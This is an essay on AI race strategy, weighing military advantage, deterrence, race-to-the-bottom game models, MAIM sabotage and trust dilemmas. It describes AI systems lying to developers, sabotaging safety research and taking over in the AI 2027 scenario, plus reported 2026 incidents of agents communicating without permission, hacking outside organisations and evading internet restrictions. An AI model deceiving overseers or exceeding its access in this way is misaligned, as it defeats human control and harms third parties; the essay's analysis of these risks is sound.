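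The coalition's advantage in 1991 also came from weapons it already had. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, and American crews had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A victory on that scale would not by itself let the winner control what happens in a rival's laboratories.

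Any weapon a superintelligence designs will also have to be tested and produced, and soldiers trained to use it, before an army can deploy it. If this takes 18 months for both sides, a leader with a two-year advantage may still have the weapon two years earlier. But the follower has those 18 months to notice the programme, copy the design, prepare a defence or attempt sabotage. The leader keeps the full two years only if the work stays secret, which becomes harder once it involves factories and thousands of people.

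Delays would be shorter for software. Anthropic expects that a government could start using a new ability in targeting, hacking or coordinating drones "in weeks, not years". This is reasonable if the army already has the drones and only needs to update them, but making a million more would take longer.

Hacking is probably the best way to turn a lead of only a few months into decisive capability. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down an opponent's military this way even before they are widely deployed. But similar tools can also help the defender. Anthropic reports that access to its Mythos Preview model allowed the developers of the Firefox browser to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A rival whose model is six months behind could use it to fix many of the weaknesses the rival expects the leader to find, but perhaps not those that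 only a superintelligence could discover.

Some AI researchers think a lead could turn into military power very quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), expects AI systems produced by such a feedback loop to develop novel weapons quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". If she is right, decisive capability is possible, but the AI might hold it, rather than the country that built the AI.

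### Whether nuclear deterrence would fail

A lead isn't decisive while a rival can answer an attack by destroying the leader's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably remove this obstacle. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak into the rival's country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. As a present-day example of missile defence, he cites Israel and its allies intercepting "99%" of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack.

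The same numbers show why nuclear weapons are different. If a defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, three get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is about 5%. For a 95% chance of stopping all 300, the defence would need a 99.98% chance of stopping each one. China has several hundred warheads and Russia has thousands.

Several layers of attack and defence would improve the odds. If a surprise attack destroys 99% of the 300 warheads and missile defence stops 99% of the rest, the chance that none gets through rises to about 97%. Supporters of racing can reasonably say that superintelligence might do better still. But the layers might fail together, for example if the leader never learned about one group of submarines. Nobody could run a full test against the real arsenal, so a president would have to trust the calculation enough to risk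 several cities.

A rival that knew it was defenceless might give in without being attacked. But the leader would first have to convince the rival of this, and demonstrating the new weapon could reveal how to defend against it. A method of finding submarines, for instance, loses much of its value once the other side knows how its submarines are being detected.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

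Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a more peaceful route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country might use its lead in AI to make its economy so much larger than all the others that it could dominate them without attacking anyone. He calls the post speculative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

With ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice as large as another stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks growth could accelerate once AI and robots can do almost all work, because a country can spend its output on making more workers, which then produce more output. He models this as

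Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's initial output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Real growth would run into physical limits before output became infinite, as the equation eventually implies.

Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they don't trade with each other. When the larger bloc has doubled its output, it is twice as large as the smaller one. When it has grown tenfold, it is six times as large, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times as large and has 98% of world output. By then the smaller bloc has almost tripled its output, but its share of world output has fallen from 40% to 2%.

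Trade makes it harder for one country to do this alone. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. If US output grew relative to other countries' as much as Britain's did during the industrial revolution, the US share would rise to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

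The leading bloc would also lose some income at first, because no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to learn to build the most advanced chipmaking machines itself. Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss, or avoid most of it by separating its economy gradually.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. A government that wanted to outgrow everyone would have to stop its own companies from selling valuable products abroad. Davidson expects strong pressure to sell, because much of the world's equipment and labour is outside the United States. American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots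 in Germany. He concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

A coalition might manage this against authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls. But Davidson notes that a majority of its members could later do the same to the rest. Members who foresee this might refuse to start, although a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

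Physical production would also take time. Davidson estimates that factories, machines and other physical capital might double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take between six and seven years. The doublings could get faster, but this is still a long time for a leader with only a one-year head start to keep its technology from spreading. Electrification gives another reason to expect delays. Commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories got much of their productivity gain from electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and production around it. AI could do much of the redesigning this time, but the new factories would still have to be built.

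A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. These are far larger than Earth's, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources, and would keep them after other countries had caught up technologically. Davidson isn't sure whether the leader could take a larger share than it had on Earth.

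Such a lead would not automatically overcome a nuclear arsenal. North Korea's economy is tiny beside the American one, but its weapons still make an attack on it extremely dangerous. The winner in Davidson's model would have better technology as well as more money, so it might eventually build a reliable defence against nuclear weapons. Until then, it would still have to bargain with nuclear-armed countries that were far behind it in wealth and technology.

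Davidson thinks even a single company might outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would need to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, then build more physical capital than everyone else owned before losing that monopoly. If it started with $1 trillion of machines and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled once a year, as in his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would take nearly nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He later added that faster doubling looked more plausible if the company began after an intelligence explosion.

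## Whether a racing developer can keep its AI safe

A lead makes the transition to superintelligence safer only if the leader gives up some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants his coalition to stop for six months at the critical moment, and Amodei wants democracies to use their lead to build more carefully. But when a rival is close, every month of safety work puts the lead at risk, and people who have spent years trying to stay ahead may think a rival is close even when it is far behind.

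Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. A state that won the race might use superintelligence to become the first to rule the whole world, but if the AI escaped its control, the AI might rule instead.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where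 s is the winning team's safety level.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which could easily decide the race if µ is 0.5 but will often make no difference if µ is 10.

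Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. In a simple case, there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. The gain and the reduction are equal when s is ½, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

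If the teams know each other's capabilities, how careful the leader can be depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then avoid disaster with about that probability. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to s = Δ/e before the second team prefers to overtake it. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that the same lead allows.

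The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a technology in which skill matters more than recklessness. Extra teams usually raise it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

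Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for proposals to put independent evaluators inside every laboratory, since the evaluators might also reveal how close the race is. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which is the main way to reduce enmity. Uncertainty can also be dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might both expect to win a war.

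The model gives some support to merging projects, as Aschenbrenner proposes, but a merger could also frighten the remaining rival. If µ is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, going from five teams to two while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 leaves the risk unchanged at 67%. A national project that alarmed China enough could cancel out the benefit of ending competition between American companies.

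None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure real developers on the model's scales. The model is too optimistic in assuming that any team can make its AI completely safe by slowing down enough. If researchers don't know how to align a superintelligence, no delay by one team is certain to be long enough. The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that safety only slows a team down, since customers don't want AI that ignores instructions. Teams in the model also choose their precautions only once, so they can't race early and slow down near the end, as most supporters of racing have in mind.

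### Two ways to use a short lead

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a story about that later decision in *AI 2027*, which they wrote after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In October 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but researchers have found signs that it is lying to them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

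In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. By the following month OpenBrain is three months ahead, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. The company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. Agent-5 gradually gains influence over the government. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared system, but the AIs have secretly designed it to serve themselves, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

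In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing memories and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so the researchers can see how. It makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

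OpenBrain regains the lead partly because the president gives it computing power taken from its American competitors. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by about 25% at first and 40% later. In January 2028 the researchers produce a system that is transparent and aligned. By April they have superintelligence, although experts disagree about whether it is safe, because earlier AIs wrote most of the tests.

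The lead is the same size at both votes, so it can't explain why one committee stops and the other doesn't. As the lead grows in the race ending, the leaders become less willing to stop. A longer lead may not make a leader more careful, though supporters of racing often assume it will. It lets the leader slow down with less risk of losing the race, but the people in charge still have to believe the evidence against a system that is helping them win.

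The successful ending also depends on solving alignment in about three months, which was partly the authors' choice. They first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible, and then looked for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. *AI 2027* says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the authors prefer a verified deal between the United States and China, as Rodriguez and Cox explain.

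### What a few months might be worth

Responding to Amodei's January 2026 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would still be about 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead and used that time to build more carefully. He expected the risk to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he thought such a lead was unlikely.

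Greenblatt put the overall chance of a takeover at about 40%. By takeover he meant misaligned AIs gaining control of resources by mostly illegitimate means, an outcome some humans might survive. These numbers are his personal judgement, but they help explain why people who agree that a careful leader would be safer can still disagree about racing. A 20% risk is half of 40%, but it is still high enough that another year of safety work may be worth a lot, as in the earlier timing examples.

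A leader with more computing power than its rival might be able to be careful without falling behind. Greenblatt suggested that it could match the computing power its rival uses to make AI more capable, and use the rest for safety. A country with five times its rival's computing power could devote four-fifths of it to safety without losing its lead. But he warned that a rival could steal the leader's models, and that once AIs were doing the research, progress might be so fast that even a five- or tenfold cut in computing power would not gain the leader much time.

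### A race with no winner

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) criticises Amodei's entente strategy and calls the race to AGI a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better placed than its rival, but in a suicide race both sides suffer enormously as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark argues that the entente strategy would almost guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone learns how to control it, so the first country to build it would lose power to the AI.

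He challenged companies that disagreed to publish their plan for controlling AGI. If a company said its plan was secret, he would assume it was lying, because a company that might lose the race would want its competitors to be able to control their systems too. That is a good argument for sharing methods that only improve safety, but some methods may also make AI more capable. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 learns how its own mind works and uses that knowledge to design a much smarter successor. A company with a method like that would have an honest reason to keep it secret.

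Tegmark's argument also depends on what one country would do if the other stopped. If both think the winner would probably lose control, each would rather have no winner than win, and should be willing to stop if it trusts the other to stop too. But if a country is sure that its rival will finish anyway, stopping alone does little to prevent the catastrophe. One reader of his essay objected that "the only winning move" is agreement, not refusing to play. Another suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than a loss of control. Someone with that view might accept a dangerous race.

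Tegmark thinks self-interest could solve part of the problem, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to lose power to a machine. He would let companies develop controllable AI tools as fast as they like, but require a quantitative safety case before anyone built AGI. He points out that regulators approve nuclear reactors only if the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. Greenblatt's 20% is 200,000 times as high, although it refers to a single event rather than a year.

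Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, argues that superintelligence would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it. He calls this "control inversion". Jack Clark recommended Aguirre's essay of that name in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), even though he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies racing. Clark also quoted Aguirre's complaint that a few companies are "rolling the dice with all our future".

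A superintelligent AI would be hard to supervise partly because of its speed. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, take in far more data and combine into groups that work better than any human organisation. If an AI works 100 times as fast as its supervisors, a day of discussion among them gives it the equivalent of 100 days to act. They could make it wait for approval, but in a race that would slow them down while a rival let its own AI continue. Competition therefore encourages each side to hand over decisions before it knows whether the AI can be trusted with them.

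An optimist can reply that people would not need to approve every decision if the AI reliably wanted what they wanted. Slower AIs that people already trust might also supervise the faster ones. Aguirre's argument is more convincing against developers who hope to control a misaligned superintelligence by watching it than against developers who have aligned one. But developers would have to align it before it became too fast for anyone to check.

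### Whether AI could do the safety work in time

The main hope for a developer with a short lead is that AI will do most of the alignment research. If AI makes that research ten times faster, three months would yield as much progress as 30 months at the old pace. Aschenbrenner relies on such automated research, and Greenblatt described it as the main hope of the AI companies that take the problem seriously.

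As with AI research in general, the gain would be smaller if people still had to do part of the work. If a fifth of it were human judgement that AI couldn't speed up, three months would yield only about 11 months' worth of research. At the twofold speed METR estimated for Anthropic's research on well-specified tasks, they would yield six months' worth. Much of alignment research is probably harder to specify, because nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI only appears to share its developers' goals.

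A misaligned AI might also do the safety research badly on purpose. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 studies how to align its successor to itself, and most of this work looks like the research its developers asked for. A developer could guard against this by using weaker systems it trusts, or by checking many small pieces of work separately. But weaker systems are slower and separate checks take time, so the developer would get less safety research done with the same lead.

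The more AI speeds up safety research, the more it could also speed up development of the next system. Greenblatt warns that several years of progress might happen in one, producing AIs so different from current ones that researchers could learn little about them from today's evidence. A developer can avoid this by using its automated researchers mainly for safety and holding back the next system. It would then get the safety research it needs without having to align a more dangerous AI, but only for as long as it was willing to let its rivals catch up.

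### What happened in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

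This is close to what the leader does in the Armstrong model, where a smaller lead means fewer precautions. A defender of the change can make the companies' usual argument that others would keep developing AI anyway. But Amodei himself estimates that the leading American laboratories are only a few months apart, so the condition for pausing may rarely be met. The promise was also most valuable in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

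Two of the companies soon had trouble controlling their own AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from one another, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scoring them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during badly configured tests going back to April.

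These incidents are evidence that developers may notice a loss of control too late, though not that the agents wanted to take over the world. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. A developer that plans to race and then stop when something goes wrong needs to find out sooner than that, especially if later systems can do much more in a week.

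OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was the first OpenAI model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

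By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would make a broader pause, stopping all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Three days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

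So companies paused despite competition, even though no law required them to. But the pauses whose length is known were short. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer that pauses for two weeks misses about 8% growth in task length. The August pauses also happened at roughly the same time, so neither company fell far behind the other. Anthropic's delay in November lasted six weeks, which would mean missing about 27% growth at the same doubling rate.

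The companies also had commercial reasons to stop, because an agent that breaks into other organisations' systems is dangerous to sell and the July attack was already public. A company would find it harder to pause over a suspicion that a model is hiding its goals when the model passes every test and customers want it. Aschenbrenner's six-month stop would give a rival that started six months behind enough time to catch up. No leading company is known to have given up that much time in 2026.

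## How rivals respond to a race

If superintelligence would let one country overrule all the others, the others have a strong reason to stop the leader before it finishes, because afterwards it would be too powerful. This is a problem for people who favour racing, because the more decisive they say the advantage would be, the more reason rivals have to attack. A leader caught up in sabotage or war may never end the period of AI risk.

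### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build this objection from two assumptions that the racers themselves make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match gradual gains or intervene early, and the jump must be large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that if both are true, a racing state would have to get past three dangers in turn.

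The first is war between great powers. A nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out war. If it thought the project had an 80% chance of ending its independence, and a limited attack had a 30% chance of causing a nuclear war, attacking might look safer. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict.

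If foreign spies can steal the leader's work, rivals keep pace and the lead disappears. Better security can prevent this, but it also gives rivals more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to beat them.
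- The leader might hide how close it is. But rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Rivals might think they could win. But that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The reply about unaware rivals is effective against someone who wants to keep a worse actor from winning. It is less effective against someone who wants to end the danger from AI. Careless companies and terrorists could be dangerous even if no other government were racing, so for that person an unaware rival is an opportunity.

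The other two dangers remain even if nobody attacks. A jump in capability sudden enough to be decisive would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overrule their own country as well as foreign ones, which could end the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

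Governments might race even if everyone would be better off without a race. Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment from the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also uses it to introduce the subject. Each of two countries chooses to race or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

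| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing create a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back along with its rival than race alone.

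| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should still race if it expects B to race, but not if it expects B to hold back. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability q. Holding back gives A an expected payoff of 4q. Racing gives it 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. The two are equal when q is 2/3, so A should hold back if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

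How much A must trust B depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. A loses two points by holding back if B races (0 instead of 2), but only one by racing if B would have held back (3 instead of 4). If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, A would need to be 80% sure that B would hold back. Katzke and Futerman use example payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, A needs to be only about 11% sure, which is why they think checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

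But a government may weigh the risks differently from the people it governs. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China's project also had a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, holding back would mean only a 2% risk to human survival. Building superintelligence would then cut the government's own risk from 20% to 10% while raising the risk to human survival from 2% to 10%.

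Governments may also value winning more than their citizens do. Suppose a country racing alone has a 75% chance of winning without a disaster, and failure is worth nothing. Leaders who think mutual restraint is worth only 60% as much as victory would rather race alone. Citizens who would gain little from their government's victory might think restraint is worth 90% as much, and so prefer restraint. Even though they agree about the risks, the leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma and the citizens are in a trust dilemma.

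Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states mainly want security, not conquest. Even so, the threat to liberal democracy might not discourage an American leader who expected to control the system, and it gives the Chinese government no reason to hold back. A rival also has to guess whether the other government wants security or domination, and it will need more trust if it suspects domination.

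### Three claims against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in the interest of even a country that is likely to win. It claims that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that winning may be worth less than they expect, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, is a better option. The paper adjusts the payoffs as its argument proceeds. The last column shows how sure a country would have to be of its rival before holding back was the better choice.

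| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Their case that racing is more dangerous starts with five possible catastrophes. A misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse an aligned one, or countries could fight a preventive war. Rapid disruption could cause society to collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems until they could no longer take it back. Alignment research directly addresses only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and working institutions, which a faster AI project can't produce much sooner.

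Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a system is dangerous achieves little if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind its rivals. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

Their second claim is that a small lead may not be enough. Someone with very advanced AI might easily dominate a country with today's systems, but not one only a step behind. They suggest, for illustration, that the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Theft and sabotage would make such a large gap hard to reach. An intelligence explosion could create one, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the winning AI.

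With the payoffs in the table, these two claims don't yet justify restraint, because at the third stage a country with even slight doubts about its rival still does better by racing. Restraint becomes attractive only when the payoff for mutual restraint is raised from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation could reduce the risk of war and help make AI safe. The higher payoff depends on whether countries can check and enforce an agreement.

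The table probably understates their case. They lower the payoff when both countries race but not, at that stage, when one races alone, even though a lone racer could also lose control of its AI. If the extra danger lowered the payoff for racing alone by one point too, that payoff would be 2 by the third stage. A country would then need to be only 50% sure that its rival wouldn't race, even without any benefit from cooperation. They warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, not their exact values, so these percentages illustrate the argument rather than estimate how much the United States should trust China.

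They don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think nobody can be that certain, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments that don't trust each other might still hold back from racing if they expected rivals to sabotage their AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. They argue that a state that tries to dominate the world with AI threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so it should expect them to disable the project.

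Sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would start by finding out what to target. Insiders could then tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers could secretly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might never be sure it had been sabotaged. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly use malware to attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles will probably be unnecessary.

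In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the main signal for rivals to sabotage an AI project would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human help. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on preventing a project from succeeding, so that starting it seems pointless, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it happens. If rivals had a 50% chance of wrecking a project in any given year, a four-year project would have only about a 6% chance of finishing.

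Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think the threat will stay stable by itself. They want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want both sides to avoid fortifying their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They don't intend this arrangement to last for decades, but hope it will delay superintelligence long enough for states to arrange something better.

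### Visibility, red lines and escalation

A country can't sabotage a project at the right moment if it doesn't know how far the project has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are much easier to see than better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast to track or spread across too many laboratories. Spying to find out more creates another problem, because the same operation could steal the leader's methods.

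Arnold worries about both missed signals and false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Even with good spies, false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and spies would detect a recursion 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. An alarm would be correct only about 32% of the time, so roughly two out of three attacks prompted by these alarms would hit a project that had not begun a recursion.

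Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that inspections would reduce the problem, and that the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to accept them. This is a good reason to want inspections, but governments would have to agree to them before a false alarm caused a war.

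Critics also say MAIM has no clear red line. One of them, David Abecassis, suggests that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years, and that states could choose an earlier threshold if necessary. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

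An exact threshold for intervening would be hard to set. As of 2026, Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. This falls short of the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, but Claude's share could keep rising without any obvious moment when a rival should intervene.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published some of the most detailed objections about escalation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country would lose much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without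 nuclear weapons. He thinks each side would grow more suspicious of the other, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that disrupting its project is self-defence. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop the leader, because the leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals could also encourage the leader to choose safer methods by reserving their worst threats for the riskiest ones. Their answer is reasonable for covert sabotage, but it is a weaker justification for missile strikes, since a government under attack is unlikely to care that its rival considers the attack defensive.

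In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts both that sabotage would work and that one country could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney question such an advantage because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side absolute power. If they are right, rivals have less reason to attack, but the case for racing is also much weaker.

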